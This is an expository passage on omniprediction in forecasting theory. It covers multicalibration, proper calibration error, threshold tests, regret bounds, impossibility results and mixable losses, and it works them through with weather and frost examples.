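Gopalan and colleagues first obtained omnipredictors for convex Lipschitz losses from multicalibration, a condition that Hébert-Johnson and co-authors proposed in 2018 to protect subgroups from systematically wrong predictions. A forecast of 20% can be right on average for all the patients who receive it, yet too low for the women among them and too high for the men. A multicalibrated forecast must be right on average at every value p within each group in a chosen collection. Gopalan and colleagues extended the condition from groups to rules f with numerical outputs, requiring f(x) to be uncorrelated with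 the outcome among cases with the same forecast.

Suppose it rained on a fraction p of the days with forecast p. If f(x) is uncorrelated with rain on those days, its average is the same on the wet days as on the dry ones. For a convex loss, replacing varying actions with their average never raises the average loss on either the wet days or the dry days. The comparator therefore does no better on these days than one fixed action, and k(p) does at least as well as any fixed action. If the two averages are only nearly equal, the Lipschitz condition keeps their losses nearly equal, so the conclusion still holds approximately.

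Multicalibration is demanding, however, because it includes ordinary calibration, whose error against an adversary must grow faster than √T. In their 2023 preprint, Garg and colleagues use multicalibration to get regret of order T^(7/8) against linear comparators and T^(3/4) against a finite class, up to logarithmic factors. After a million days, T^(7/8) is about 178,000 and T^(3/4) is about 32,000, while √T is 1,000.

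Multicalibration is harder to achieve partly because it guarantees more than the definition of omniprediction requires. It protects users even if the comparator and the loss can both change with the forecast, a goal called swap omniprediction. In the earlier 10,000-day example, no single threshold user lost more than 100 from the miscalibration. If we choose a different user for each forecast, with a threshold right next to it, the losses add up to 1,000, which is the whole calibration error. Garg and colleagues use this connection to calibration error to prove that no forecaster can guarantee swap omniprediction with regret of order √T. Ordinary omniprediction can be achieved with regret of order √T, but this requires a different method.

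### One identity for every loss

The route starts from the loss gap, Δ(a) = ℓ(a, 1) − ℓ(a, 0). The loss of any action a is ℓ(a, 0) + y·Δ(a), and its expected loss under the forecast is R(a, p) = ℓ(a, 0) + p·Δ(a). Subtracting one from the other gives

ℓ(a, y) = R(a, p) + (y − p)·Δ(a).

So the actual loss is the loss that the forecast led one to expect, plus the forecast error multiplied by how much the outcome matters. We can write this once for the user's action k(p) and once for the comparator's action q, and subtract again:

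ℓ(k(p), y) − ℓ(q, y) = (y − p)·(Δ(k(p)) − Δ(q)) − d,

where d = R(q, p) − R(k(p), p). Since k(p) has the lowest expected loss under p, d is never negative. Liu and colleagues build their algorithms on this identity. It requires nothing of the loss except that a best action exists, so the loss may be improper, jumpy or perverse.

For the threshold rule λ_v, the gap is 1 − v for forecasts below v and −v for forecasts at or above v. The user's gap minus the comparator's is 1 if only the comparator acts, −1 if only the user acts, and 0 if both or neither act. When only one acts, d is |v − p|. For example, when the forecast is 40% and the barometer is low, the host stays out, while following the rule would mean moving indoors. If it rains, the identity gives 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, which is what the host loses by staying out.

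Adding up over all days and dropping d, which can only help the user, gives

regret against f ≤ Σ_t (y_t − p_t)·Δ(k(p_t)) − Σ_t (y_t − p_t)·Δ(f(x_t)).

The regret is therefore small if the forecast errors are uncorrelated with both the user's gap and the comparator's gap. The table shows how forecasters can fail either condition, giving the host's regret against the barometer rule for three forecasters. The "muddled" forecaster states 20% when the barometer is high. When the barometer is low, this forecaster states 40% on rainy days and 90% on dry days.

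| Forecaster | Σ (y − p)·Δ(k(p)) | Σ (y − p)·Δ(f(x)) | Total d | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% every day | 0 | −10 | 5 | 5 |
| Muddled | 18 | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| 60% if low, 20% if high | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The constant forecast is calibrated, so its errors are uncorrelated with anything that depends only on the forecast. But it is too low on low-barometer days and too high on high-barometer days. The muddled forecasts add up to the right number of wet days for each barometer reading, 30 for low and 10 for high. But on low-barometer days, they are too low when the host stays out and too high when the host moves indoors.

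The sum with Δ(k(p)) is the user's actual total loss minus the total that the forecasts led the user to expect. In the 100-night frost record, the farmer expected a total of 10.1 under λ_0.3 and lost 12.4, so the sum is 2.3. The sum with Δ(f(x)) is the same difference for someone who follows the comparator. If outcomes were random draws with the stated probabilities, no comparator could have a lower expected loss than k. When both sums are close to zero, the actual totals are close to the expected ones, so the comparator can't be much better on the actual outcomes either. Okoroafor and colleagues take this argument from the 2022 paper on outcome indistinguishability by Gopalan, Hu and others.

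### Tests on the forecasts

A forecaster who serves unknown users has to make the first sum small for every loss at once. This is easier because Δ(k(p)) never increases with p, whatever the loss. Δ(k(p)) is the gap of the induced loss, which is proper and therefore bimonotone.

Take a loss between 0 and 1, so that its gap lies between −1 and 1. Draw a number u uniformly between −1 and 1, and replace the gap with 1 if it is above u and with −1 if it isn't. On average this gives back the gap. For instance, a gap of 0.4 is above u with probability 0.7, and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Because the gap never rises with p, each u splits the forecasts at a single point, with 1 below it and −1 above. The first sum is therefore an average of threshold tests of the form

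S(v) = Σ over days with p_t < v of (y_t − p_t) − Σ over days with p_t ≥ v of (y_t − p_t),

and it can't be larger in size than the largest of these tests. (Forecasts that fall exactly on the splitting point make no difference to this bound, since raising v slightly moves them to the other side.)

Okoroafor and colleagues define the proper calibration error as the largest size of Σ (y_t − p_t)·Δ(p_t) over all bounded proper losses. Since every induced loss is proper, this error is also the largest surprise any user can face, even with an improper loss. For losses between −1 and 1, they prove that the error is at least the largest threshold test and at most twice that test.

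Ordinary calibration error allows any weights between −1 and 1 on the forecasts, while proper calibration error allows only the gaps of proper losses, which never rise as the forecast increases. Proper calibration error can therefore be much smaller. Suppose a forecaster uses each of the values 21%, 22%, …, 80% on 100 days, and it rains on 10 more days than forecast for each odd value and 10 fewer for each even value. The ordinary calibration error is 600, but neighbouring errors cancel in every threshold test, so no test gives an error above 20.

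A user with squared loss would still gain 60 by relabelling these forecasts, so a small proper calibration error doesn't guarantee low swap regret. Low swap regret doesn't guarantee a small proper calibration error either. In the 10,000-day example, it rained too often after forecasts below 50% and too rarely after the others, so the threshold test at 50% is 1,000, although no threshold user could gain more than 100 by relabelling. Okoroafor and colleagues conclude that neither proper calibration error nor the calibration decision loss controls the other. Proper calibration error measures how far users' losses differ from what they expected, while the calibration decision loss measures how much they could have reduced those losses by relabelling.

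### Tests on the comparators

The second requirement, that forecast errors be uncorrelated with functions of the context, is called multiaccuracy. In the barometer example, the forecasts must add up to 30 over the low-barometer days and to 10 over the high-barometer days. Unlike multicalibration, multiaccuracy doesn't require this separately at each forecast value. In the second requirement, the functions are the gaps Δ(f(x)), one for each combination of a loss and a comparator.

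Bimonotone losses matter at this point. The comparator picks its action q directly, without going through k, so nothing guarantees that Δ(q) moves in one direction. If the loss is bimonotone, however, Δ(q) never rises with q, and the averaging argument works again. The second sum is then an average of tests S_f(v), which have the same form as S(v) but sort the days by whether the comparator's action f(x_t) is below v. For any bimonotone loss between 0 and 1,

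regret against f ≤ (largest |S(v)|) + (largest |S_f(v)|).

Both terms depend only on the forecasts, the outcomes and the comparator's actions, so the same bound holds for every bimonotone loss in this range.

A loss that is not bimonotone may need other tests. Under the fine for vagueness, for example, the gap is 1 when the action is between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0 otherwise, so the test has to pick out the days when the comparator recommends an action in that range. Two threshold tests, one at each end of the range, are enough. In general, the amount of testing needed depends on how much the gap rises and falls. The gap can fall steadily even if the loss isn't bimonotone, as it does for the greenhouse dial.

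The argument doesn't require the loss to be convex, because it never averages the comparator's actions. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes the result that calibration and multiaccuracy together are enough, even without convexity, as the stronger version of the omniprediction theorem. It extends this result to more than two outcomes and to losses that depend on information about the individual.

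### Passing all the tests at once

Okoroafor and colleagues give an online algorithm for the tests on the forecasts. The forecaster keeps two weights for every threshold test, one for the test with a plus sign and one for the test with a minus sign. Each weight grows exponentially with that signed test's total so far, so the tests closest to failing count most. Each morning, the forecaster computes g(p), the weighted sum of the tests' signs at each candidate forecast p. Stating p then adds g(p)·(y − p) to the weighted total, where y is the outcome.

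If g(0) is zero or negative, the forecaster states 0%, which adds g(0)·y, so the total can't rise. If g(1) is positive, the forecaster states 100%, which adds g(1)·(y − 1), so the total can't rise then either. Otherwise g changes from positive to nonpositive between two neighbouring candidates, which are 1/T apart. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, with the odds set so that g(p) is zero on average. The outcome then has little effect, and the expected addition is at most 1/T. Over T days, the largest test stays within order √(T·log T), and no forecaster can do better than order √T.

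To add comparators, the forecaster includes the tests for Δ(f(x_t)) in the same weighted sum. Once the context is known, each of these tests adds a fixed number to g, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. For finite classes of |F| comparators and |L| losses, the expected regret is of order √(T·log(|F|·|L|·T)).

Hu and colleagues construct a game with vector payoffs in which a player can achieve either of two goals but not both. A forecaster, however, can meet both requirements together because every test multiplies the same error, y − p, so a single choice of p can balance the weighted sum of all the tests. Hu and colleagues use this structure to extend the method to k possible outcomes, where it needs about ε^−(k+1) observations for an error of ε. They cite a lower bound showing that any method based on calibration and multiaccuracy needs a number of observations exponential in k.

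Keeping a separate weight for every comparator is impractical if there are billions of them. Okoroafor and colleagues replace all the comparator tests with a single test. Each day, a second learning algorithm supplies this test by looking for the function Δ(f(x)) most correlated with the forecast errors so far. The forecaster then needs only one weight for the comparators.

Replacing ordinary calibration with proper calibration also reduces the data a predictor needs in the batch setting. According to Okoroafor and colleagues, the earlier method, based on ordinary calibration and multiaccuracy, needed a sample of order 1/ε^10 to get within ε of the best comparator. Their method needs order 1/ε² times a measure of the comparators' complexity, which is about the same as for a single loss. For ε = 0.1, 1/ε^10 is 10 billion and 1/ε² is 100. Their predictor chooses at random among many simple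 rules. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) applies the same reduction to predictors that don't randomise, again with threshold tests on the forecasts and multiaccuracy tests for Δ(f(x)).

### A √T guarantee for 0-or-1 comparators

Garg and colleagues had already obtained a √T rate, up to logarithmic factors, in a narrower setting and by a more direct method. Their comparators form a finite class and output only 0 or 1, as the barometer rule does.

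Their forecaster controls regret directly, without testing the errors. For each comparator f, output b, threshold v and constant forecast a, it keeps a running total of how much more a user with threshold v has lost by following the forecasts than by always acting on a, over the days when f output b. The forecasts are multiples of 1/m, and the thresholds are multiples of a smaller step, 1/m′. Each morning, the forecaster gives every total a weight that grows exponentially with its size. It then chooses a random forecast that minimizes the weighted sum of today's additions under the worse of the two outcomes.

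Suppose first that the forecaster knows today's chance of rain, z, and states the nearest multiple of 1/m. If a user's threshold is more than 1/m from z, the forecast and z are on the same side of it, and the user takes the right action. If the threshold is closer, the two actions have almost the same expected loss. Either way, the forecast adds at most 2/m to any running total. By a general theorem about such games, a forecaster who does not know z does nearly as well. For V-shaped losses, which lie between −1 and 1, the expected value of the largest running total is at most

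8·√(T·ln(2·|F|·m′²)) + 2T/m.

With a million days, 100 comparators, m = 1,000 and m′ = 2,000, the bound is about 38,200, or 0.038 per day. With 10,000 comparators it rises only to about 42,100. The computation grows much faster, and 100 comparators already require about 400 million running totals.

For a threshold user, the bound on regret against f follows directly. On days when f outputs b, the comparator acts like the constant forecast b, so the regret against f is the sum of two running totals, one for each output of f.

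The extension to every bounded proper loss uses the frequency of rain in each group. Let β_b be the fraction of wet days among the days on which f said b. Under a proper loss, the constant forecast β_b does at least as well on those days as the constant forecast b. The regret against β_b is a weighted sum of the regrets of threshold users, so it is at most twice the largest of them. A threshold user can only act or not act, so the constant forecasts 0 and 1 already cover every possible β_b. With m = √T and m′ = 2m, the total regret is of order √(T·log(|F|·T)). (The constants in the preprint are too small by a factor of 2, because they count only one of the two groups, but this doesn't affect the order.)

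The last step covers bimonotone losses, which may be improper. By the endpoint property, k(0) and k(1) never do worse than the actions 0 and 1. The comparator's loss is therefore at least the induced loss of forecasting f(x). The induced loss is proper, so the previous result applies, and the regret under the bimonotone loss is also of order √T, up to logarithms.

### Does the theorem need bimonotone losses?

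Garg and colleagues state the theorem only for bimonotone losses, but their bound for groups of days also implies a result for any loss with values between −1 and 1 that has a best action for every probability. This result is not in the preprint but follows from the bound by the argument below.

Take a comparator f and the n_b days on which it said b. The comparator took the action b on all of them, and a fraction β_b of them were wet, so its total loss was n_b·R(b, β_b). The action k(β_b) has the lowest expected loss under the probability β_b, and therefore

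n_b·R(k(β_b), β_b) ≤ n_b·R(b, β_b).

The left-hand side is the total induced loss of the constant forecast β_b on those days. So the user's regret against f on those days is at most the forecasts' regret against β_b under the induced loss.

The induced loss is proper and lies between −1 and 1, whatever the shape of ℓ. As before, its regret against β_b is at most twice the largest regret of any threshold user on the same days, and the algorithm keeps the threshold users' regret to order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Adding the two groups' regrets gives the same bound as for proper losses. The argument doesn't require ℓ(a, 0) to rise or ℓ(a, 1) to fall as a goes from 0 to 1, so the theorem doesn't need bimonotonicity.

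The endpoint step compares the comparator's action b with the forecast b, and the proof for proper losses then moves from the forecast b to β_b. Only the first comparison requires the loss to be bimonotone, and going directly from the action b to the forecast β_b skips it.

The perverse loss 1 − |a − y| is a useful check because the endpoint property fails for it. The check uses the barometer rule and the same 100 days.

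| Barometer | Days | Wet days | Rule's action | Rule's loss | k(β_b) | Loss from k(β_b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 30 | 1 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| High | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 1 | 10 |

The inequality fails on some individual days but holds for each group's total. Following the rule gives a loss of 70, while the best fixed action in each group gives a loss of 30. The forecasts must achieve a loss of at most 30 plus the regret bound, so they also compete with the rule.

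The guarantee is therefore stronger than its wording suggests. It covers the best use anyone could make of the rule's two outputs, including reversing them. It would still hold if the outputs were the words "low" and "high", and it doesn't depend on numbering the actions so that 1 suits a wet day.

The regret identity leads to the same conclusion. If f outputs only 0 or 1, the gap Δ(f(x)) is always Δ(0) or Δ(1), so the second sum equals Δ(0) times the total forecast error on the days when f output 0, plus Δ(1) times the total error on the days when f output 1. If both total errors are small, this sum is small for every bounded loss. As before, threshold tests are enough to bound the sum involving Δ(k(p)) for any loss.

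Bimonotonicity becomes useful when a comparator has more than two possible outputs. With N outputs, the argument by groups divides the days into N groups and adds N bounds. For a bimonotone loss, the comparator's gap is an average of threshold tests, however many outputs there are. Liu and colleagues list a bound by Okoroafor and colleagues of order √(T·log(|F|·N)), up to logarithms in T. It holds for all losses of bounded variation, which include all bounded bimonotone losses. Doubling N doubles the number of groups but adds only a constant to the logarithm in this bound. Both bounds are useless for a comparator that can output any number between 0 and 1, because N is then unlimited.

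## For which losses and comparators do the guarantees fail?

No algorithm can guarantee low regret for every bounded proper loss when the comparators can output any number between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues prove this using only two comparators, f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x + 1/4. For any forecaster and any number of days T, some sequence of contexts and outcomes and some proper loss with values between 0 and 1 lead to an expected regret of at least T/12.

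Every proper loss is bimonotone, so the theorem also rules out low regret simultaneously for all bounded bimonotone losses, and for the larger class of losses with bounded variation.

### Hiding a threshold among coin tosses

Suppose a fair coin decides whether each day is wet or dry, and each day's context is the midpoint of an interval. The interval starts as the numbers between 1/3 and 5/12, so the first context is 0.375. After a wet day we keep the lower half of the interval, and after a dry day the upper half.

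| Day | Context x | Weather | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3750 | wet | 0.3333 to 0.3750 |
| 2 | 0.3542 | dry | 0.3542 to 0.3750 |
| 3 | 0.3646 | dry | 0.3646 to 0.3750 |
| 4 | 0.3698 | wet | 0.3646 to 0.3698 |

A user whose threshold lies in the last interval, say at 0.367, is right every day by following f₁, because the contexts on the two wet days are above 0.367 and those on the two dry days are below it. This works for any weather. After a wet day we keep only numbers below that day's context, and after a dry day only numbers above it, so the final threshold is on the correct side of every context. In the same way, f₂ is right every day for a user with the threshold 0.617.

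If f₁ were the only comparator, the forecaster could copy it by stating x every day. But x is always below 0.42, so the user with the threshold 0.617 would never act and would lose 0.383 on every wet day. If the forecaster copied f₂ instead, the first user would act every day and lose 0.367 on every dry day.

No other forecast serves both users. A forecast of 50% or more makes the first user act, at a loss of at least 1/3 if the day is dry. A forecast below 50% makes the second user stay put, at a loss of at least 1/3 if it rains. The coin is fair, so the two users' expected losses add up to at least 1/6 a day, and at least one of the users loses an average of 1/12 or more. That user's comparator loses nothing, so the whole loss is regret. (These are averages over the coin tosses, so some particular sequence of weather must be at least this bad.)

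A forecaster who states 50% every day gives the true probability and still fails. This forecaster would do at least as well, on average, as any comparator if we fixed the user in advance. But we choose the user after seeing the weather, and the class of proper losses contains a suitable user for every possible sequence. The proof uses 2^T different losses for T days. The earlier bound for finite sets of losses, of order √(T·log(|F|·|L|·T)), doesn't help because the logarithm of 2^T is about 0.69T, which makes the bound proportional to T.

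The jump in the threshold rule is essential. After 20 days the interval is less than a ten-millionth wide, so nearly all later contexts are practically the same number. Under squared loss, f₁ would do no better on those days than a constant forecast. Such small differences between contexts matter only if the loss jumps somewhere inside the interval, and the forecaster doesn't know where the jump is.

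In the previous section's terms, the forecaster can still pass every threshold test on the forecasts but fails the tests on the comparators. If the forecast is always 50%, the forecast error is −1/2 on every day when f₁(x) is below the hidden threshold and 1/2 on every other day, so the test at that threshold equals −T/2.

### Comparators with few outputs

If a comparator outputs only 0 or 1, the adversary cannot exploit the choice of threshold. For every threshold above 0, the output 0 is below it and the output 1 is not, so moving the threshold never changes what the comparator recommends. The comparator therefore sorts the days in one way instead of infinitely many, which is why Garg and colleagues could prove a √T guarantee for such comparators.

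The same reasoning works for any finite set of outputs. Okoroafor and colleagues point out that raising a threshold to the next possible output doesn't change the comparator's recommendation on any day, so there are only as many thresholds to test as outputs.

In their introduction, Liu and colleagues state a regret bound of order √(T·log|F|), up to logarithms in T, for any finite class F of comparators and all losses of bounded variation. This contradicts the impossibility theorem, since the functions x and x + 1/4 form a finite class. The theorem in the body of the paper also requires all the comparators' outputs to belong to one finite set Γ that includes 0 and 1, and it gives regret of order √(T·log(|Γ|·|F|·T)). Liu and colleagues call this condition unnatural, but their own result shows that some such condition is necessary.

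The condition is mild in practice. With two comparators, a million days and outputs rounded to whole percentages, the expression is about 4,400. With 64-bit numbers, which can take at most 2^64 values, it is only about 7,700. The interval-halving trick needs about one new binary digit per day, so with 64-bit numbers it would run out of digits after about fifty days.

Lipschitz losses need no condition on the outputs. Okoroafor and colleagues obtain regret of order √T, up to logarithms, for all Lipschitz losses at once and any finite class of comparators. This result may look too strong, because every threshold user can be given a Lipschitz loss. Suppose the user can take any action a between 0 and 1, like the farmer who covers a share of the field, with a loss of v·a on a dry day and (1 − v)·(1 − a) on a wet one. The best action is always 0 or 1 and switches at p = v, so the induced loss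 is λ_v.

The comparator's output means different things under the two losses. Under the Lipschitz loss, an output of 0.375 is an action, three-eighths of the full one, and it has nearly the same loss as 0.354. Under λ_v, 0.375 is a forecast, which the user's threshold turns into either the full action or no action. The impossibility theorem applies only when the output is a forecast.

### Mixable losses

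Some losses allow much lower regret than √T. A loss is mixable if, for some β above 0 and every random forecast P, there is a single forecast p that satisfies

e^(−β·ℓ(p, y)) ≥ the average of e^(−β·ℓ(P, y))

for both y = 0 and y = 1. The exponential turns a low loss into a high score, so the single forecast has to score at least as well as the random one does on average, whatever the weather.

For log loss with β = 1, the score is the probability given to what happened, so the average of P meets the condition exactly. Squared loss meets it with β = 2. For example, a forecast that is 0% or 100% with equal chances has an average score of about 0.57 whether the day is wet or dry, while a forecast of 50% scores about 0.61. The 0–1 loss fails the condition for every β. The same random forecast averages (1 + e^(−β))/2 for either outcome, but any single forecast is wrong for one outcome and scores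 only e^(−β) there.

Liu and colleagues also characterize mixable proper losses by the weight w(v) they put on each threshold v. This weight must be at most 1/(β·v(1 − v)) at almost every v, which is 1/β times the weight that log loss puts there. Squared loss, the spherical score and every other Lipschitz proper loss qualify. Boosting's loss does not, because its weight grows faster than that of log loss near 0 and 1. At a threshold of 0.01%, it is already 50 times as large. Threshold rules don't qualify either, because they put all their weight at one point.

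For a finite set of mixable proper losses, the regret need not grow with T at all. Liu and colleagues credit this result to Alexey Chernov and Vladimir Vovk in 2009. The idea is to give each pair of a comparator and a loss the weight e^(β·R), where R is the regret so far for that pair. If a loss is proper and mixable, then for any forecasts p and q

(1 − p)·e^(β(ℓ(p, 0) − ℓ(q, 0))) + p·e^(β(ℓ(p, 1) − ℓ(q, 1))) ≤ 1.

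In words, if the chance of rain really is p, then stating p doesn't raise the weight on average, whatever the comparator's output q.

Let G₀(p) and G₁(p) be the factors by which the total weight of all pairs changes if the forecaster states p and the day is dry or wet, respectively. By the inequality, (1 − p)·G₀(p) + p·G₁(p) is at most 1. If the two factors are equal at some p, both are at most 1 there, and the forecaster states that p. Otherwise, the same factor is larger at every p, because both are continuous. If G₀ is larger, the forecaster states 0%, where the inequality implies that G₀ is at most 1, so G₁ is also below 1. If G₁ is larger, the forecaster states 100% for the same reason.

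The total weight therefore never exceeds its starting value, which is the number of pairs, |F|·|L|. No pair's weight can exceed the total, so every regret is at most ln(|F|·|L|)/β. With 100 comparators and two losses, squared and log, the regret is at most 2.7 under squared loss and 5.3 under log loss, regardless of the number of days.

### All mixable losses at once

There are infinitely many mixable proper losses, so the forecaster can't keep a weight for each one. Liu and colleagues instead keep a weight for each pair of comparator and threshold v. A mixable loss spreads its weight over many thresholds, so it is enough to keep the average regret low over each range of thresholds. They don't have to control the regret at any single threshold, which the impossibility theorem forbids.

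Their rate comes from balancing two costs. Let η be the learning rate, which sets how quickly the weights respond to past errors. Learning slowly costs a total of order log|F|/η. Learning quickly has a cost of order η per day at each threshold that separates the forecast p from the comparator's output. But the regret identity from the previous section also contains the term d, which lowers the regret by |v − p| at each of those thresholds. This gain exceeds the cost everywhere except within η of the forecast, which leaves a net cost of only order η² per day. The total is then of order log|F|/η + T·η², and the best η is about (log|F|/T)^(1/3). The resulting regret is of order T^(1/3)·(log|F|)^(2/3)/β, up to logarithms in T. (Mixable losses can have very large weights near 0 and 1, so the algorithm scales its corrections by p(1 − p).)

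No forecaster can improve on the exponent 1/3, even if the losses are also Lipschitz. For a million days, the proof uses 100 phases of 10,000 days each. Within a phase, it rains independently each day with a fixed probability, which rises by 0.1 percentage points from one phase to the next. One comparator is 0.01 percentage points too high and the other is 0.01 points too low.

By chance, the number of wet days in a phase typically differs from its expected value by about 40. After the last day, we sort the phases into those with too much rain and those with too little. We then build two losses, each with weight only around the chances of rain in one group. The high comparator does well under the first loss and the low comparator under the second. The forecaster can't know in advance which phases will fall in which group. The sum of the two losses is the same proper loss whichever group each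 phase falls in, so on average the forecaster does best on the sum by stating the true chances. Each phase therefore adds a fixed amount to the combined regret. Using more phases makes each one shorter and its random variation relatively larger, so the comparators have to be further apart. Beyond about T^(1/3) phases, their ranges would overlap.

For losses with Lipschitz constant 1, the proof guarantees a regret of only T^(1/3)/2000, or 0.05 after a million days. This establishes how fast the regret must grow, but gives little information about its size in any realistic record. The growth is still faster than for regret against the base rate, which is of order log T for these losses when the forecaster predicts the past average.

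The table lists the rates for a finite class of comparators. The sizes leave out constants and logarithms, except in the last row, where the bound is exact.

| Losses | Comparators' outputs | Regret | Size at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finite set of mixable proper losses | any | constant in T | a few |
| All mixable proper losses | any | T^(1/3) | 100 |
| All Lipschitz losses | any | √T | 1,000 |
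| All losses of bounded variation | from a finite set | √T | 1,000 |
| All bounded proper losses | any | at least T/12 | 83,333 |

The bound in the Lipschitz row can't go below √T. Absolute error is Lipschitz, and a user who chooses actions to minimize expected absolute error under the forecasts incurs the 0–1 loss, for which coin tosses force regret of order √T. Liu and colleagues combine the methods behind the first three rows into one algorithm that achieves constant regret under squared and log loss, T^(1/3) under every other mixable proper loss, and √T under every Lipschitz loss.

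### Data from a fixed distribution

The interval-halving construction needs each context to depend on the previous day's weather. In the batch setting every context is an independent draw, so the difficulty disappears. Suppose the contexts are random numbers and a fair coin decides the weather on each of 10,000 days. For any cutoff, the numbers of wet and dry days above it differ by on the order of √10,000 = 100, so even the best cutoff in hindsight is right on only slightly more than half the days.

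The usual measure of how much data this takes is the VC dimension, the largest number of contexts that a class of yes-or-no rules can label in every possible way. Cutoffs on a single number have VC dimension 1, because no cutoff puts the smaller of two numbers above it and the larger below. For adversarial sequences, the relevant measure is the Littlestone dimension, the largest number of rounds in which an adversary can choose each context based on the earlier labels so that every sequence of labels fits some rule in the class. It is infinite for cutoffs, because the adversary can keep halving the interval of cutoffs that fit the labels so far.

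Let d be the VC dimension of the yes-or-no rules obtained by applying a cutoff to a comparator. For all losses of bounded variation, the batch method of Okoroafor and colleagues from the previous section then needs about d/ε² observations, up to logarithms, even if the comparators can output any number. However, it must search through a huge list of rules. Their faster version relies on a subroutine that finds the best rule for a given sample, and may need about d/ε⁴ observations. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 1,000 and 100,000. Okoroafor and colleagues leave open whether a fast method must use the extra observations.

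Both of those methods produce randomised predictors. In *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) construct a deterministic one with an error of order √(d/n) from n observations, up to logarithmic factors. That is the best possible rate even for the 0–1 loss alone. They use part of the data to find the best comparator for each threshold on a fine grid, then merge the recommendations into one forecast.

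The merging is simplest with two thresholds, such as the farmer's 30% and a neighbour's 50%. The forecast should be above 50% if both rules lead to covering, below 30% if neither does, and in between if only the farmer's does. If only the neighbour's rule leads to covering, the rules contradict each other, because the neighbour's implies a chance of frost above 50% and the farmer's implies one below 30%. For those nights, Gibbs and Tibshirani use the frequency of frost in the data to decide.

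They assume that users don't act when the forecast equals their threshold, and that adding a constant to a comparator gives another comparator in the class. They consider neither assumption critical in practice.

The older route to omniprediction, through ordinary calibration and multiaccuracy, requires more data. No method can guarantee an error below order n^(−2/5) for both conditions together from n observations, even when the only function in the multiaccuracy test is x itself. Checking calibration requires forecasts that repeat, so the forecaster must use few values, but keeping the errors uncorrelated with x requires forecasts that vary with x. For an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, the older route needs at least 100,000 observations, while 10,000 would otherwise be enough.

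Even with a fixed distribution, the comparators can't be unrestricted. If the class includes every function of the context, the largest regret per day over bounded proper losses depends on the average distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities. Gibbs and Tibshirani show that this regret is at most twice the distance and at least the square of the distance divided by 210. If the true probabilities vary smoothly with ten measurements, learning them to within 0.1 on average can take about 10^12 observations, again ignoring constants.

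### Swap omniprediction

In swap omniprediction, an opponent picks a loss ℓ_p and a comparator f_p for each value p that the forecaster has used, and the regret is

Σ_p Σ over days with p_t = p of [ℓ_p(k_p(p), y_t) − ℓ_p(f_p(x_t), y_t)],

where k_p is the post-processing map for ℓ_p. According to Okoroafor and colleagues, for convex losses this guarantee is equivalent to multicalibration.

As in the earlier 10,000-day example, the opponent can turn the whole calibration error into regret by picking, for each forecast, a user whose threshold is right next to that forecast. This works as long as the comparators include the constants 0 and 1.

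Any lower bound on calibration error is therefore also a lower bound on swap omniprediction. Garg and colleagues used the bound known in 2023, T^0.528, and the same argument with the newer calibration bound gives T^0.54389.

In 2026 Princewill Okoroafor proved two upper bounds that appear to contradict the T^0.54389 lower bound. Liu and colleagues report that one is a swap regret of order √T, up to logarithms, for all bounded proper losses when the comparators have finitely many outputs, and the other is of order T^(1/3) for all convex, 1-Lipschitz proper losses. Since √T is smaller than T^0.54389, the first bound must be for a weaker notion of swap regret, in which the user keeps one loss throughout and only the comparator changes with the forecast. Hu and Wu's forecaster achieves nearly the same rate under this weaker notion when the comparators are constants.

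The T^(1/3) bound avoids the conflict for a different reason. Under a proper loss with Lipschitz constant 1, predicting p when the true frequency is r adds at most (p − r)² to a user's loss per day. The opponent's strategy requires a user whose loss increases by about |p − r|, which is impossible with a loss this smooth.

### More than two outcomes

Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for rain, snow and dry weather. Each user still has a best action for every forecast, and the induced loss is still proper. But the forecasts now fill a triangle instead of a line segment, so the lowest expected loss L is a concave surface over the triangle. Kleinberg et al. and Hu et al. showed that threshold rules have no simple replacement here, and the example of a newspaper that prints the most likely kind of weather illustrates why.

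The newspaper loses 1 whenever it is wrong, so L is 1 minus the largest of the three probabilities. This surface has three flat pieces, which meet along three creases that form a Y centred at the forecast that gives each outcome one third. The surface for a yes-or-no bet has two flat pieces and one straight crease that runs across the whole triangle of forecasts. Adding bets with positive weights can't cancel a crease, so the creases of any such sum also run from edge to edge. No sum of bets can reproduce the Y, because its arms stop in the middle. Adding all Y-shaped losses to the family would cover the newspaper's loss, but users with more options have more complicated networks of creases.

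Bimonotonicity doesn't carry over directly either, because it relies on the actions forming a line with one outcome at each end. With three outcomes, a forecast can give more probability to what happened and still deserve a larger penalty. Take Brier's score, which adds up the squared errors for all the outcomes, on a rainy day:

| Forecast (rain, snow, dry) | Brier's score if it rains |
|---|---|
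| 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.375 |
| 52%, 48%, 0% | 0.461 |

The second forecast has the higher chance of rain and the higher loss, although the Brier score is strictly proper. Moving a forecast straight towards certainty of rain, so that the chances of snow and dry weather shrink in proportion, still never raises a proper loss on a rainy day. But most pairs of forecasts don't lie on such a path. With three outcomes, the loss gap is also a pair of numbers, so we can no longer split the forecasts at a single point, as the threshold tests do.

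Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the comparators' output to a real-valued score t_i for each outcome. The loss is ω(t) − t_y, where ω is a convex function and t_y is the score of the outcome that happened. These are the losses of generalised linear models, including the one used in logistic regression. Whatever ω is, the difference between the losses for two outcomes is the difference between their scores, so one set of tests on the comparators covers infinitely many losses.

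Every proper loss takes this form once its forecasts are converted into suitable scores. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the comparator outputs its scores directly and they don't pass through a user's threshold.

For linear comparators of bounded size, the sample size given earlier for k outcomes is about k·(1/ε)^(k+1), regardless of the number of features. For ε = 0.1, this is 30,000 with three outcomes and 10^12 with ten. The best earlier method, from 2025, allowed only finitely many comparators and had an exponent of 4k + 2, so it would have needed about 10^14 observations with three outcomes. With two outcomes, the general formula has an exponent of 3, but the method that uses threshold rules needs only about 1/ε² observations.
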